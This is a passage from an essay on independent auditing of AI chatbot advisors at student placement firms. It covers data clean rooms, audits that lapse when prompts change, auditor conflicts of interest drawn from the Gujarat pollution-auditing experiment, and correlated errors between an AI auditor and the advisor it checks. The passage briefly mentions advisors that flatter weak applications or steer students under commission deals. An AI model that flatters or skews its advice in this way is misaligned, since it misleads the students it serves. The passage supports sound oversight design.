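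Students' privacy needs separate protection because their conversations may contain bank balances, grades and visa refusals. Most tests can use invented students. When the auditor needs real conversations, for example to check which students got a particular prompt, the firm can remove names, and the auditor can work on the firm's computers and take away only totals. Brundage and colleagues describe similar "clean rooms" in company mergers, where selected people examine confidential files in isolation. They also mention trials of secure hardware that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests. So far, these trials have covered only small systems that were not in public use.

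An audit can also go out of date the day after the auditor leaves, if the firm adds even one line to the chatbot's system prompt. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change. For a placement firm, a new prompt, a new model or a new commission agreement could each trigger new tests.

### When the operator pays the auditor

An auditor has a conflict of interest much like the education agent's when the operator chooses and pays them, because the operator is more likely to rehire an auditor who approves its chatbot. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms.

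The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. The law required each plant to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year. The system already had safeguards that resemble current proposals for AI. Auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

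The researchers left about half of the plants under these rules and changed the rules for the rest. They randomly assigned auditors to those plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Plants reported paying their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. The new rules made false passes about 80 percent less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the plant was not paying them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted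 more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Because Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, for example, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and repeat measurements would be less effective if lenient auditors could still attract clients.

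A regulator could copy most of this design for AI advisors. Recruiters would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign auditors by lottery, and a second team would repeat some of the tests without warning. This should work well for coverage and payments, since two teams can check whether a catalog contains the Munich program as objectively as engineers can measure smoke. It would work less well for flattery, because honest auditors can disagree about how much praise a weak application deserves. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers or through an industry levy, but say there is little evidence yet on how well either works.

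Changing who pays evaluators would not remove every conflict of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from a group of AI evaluation organizations. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator. Assigning evaluators at random would weaken the threat of lost access, because the company could no longer choose who comes back. A waiting period before evaluators can work for companies they have inspected would help with job offers.

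An AI auditor has no career to protect, but it may share the advisor's blind spots if both run on the same model. Suppose the firm's own checks and an AI auditor each miss 20 percent of faults. Both will miss 4 percent of faults (0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes are independent, but 12 percent (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The AI auditor should therefore run on a model from a different developer, and people should check some of its work.
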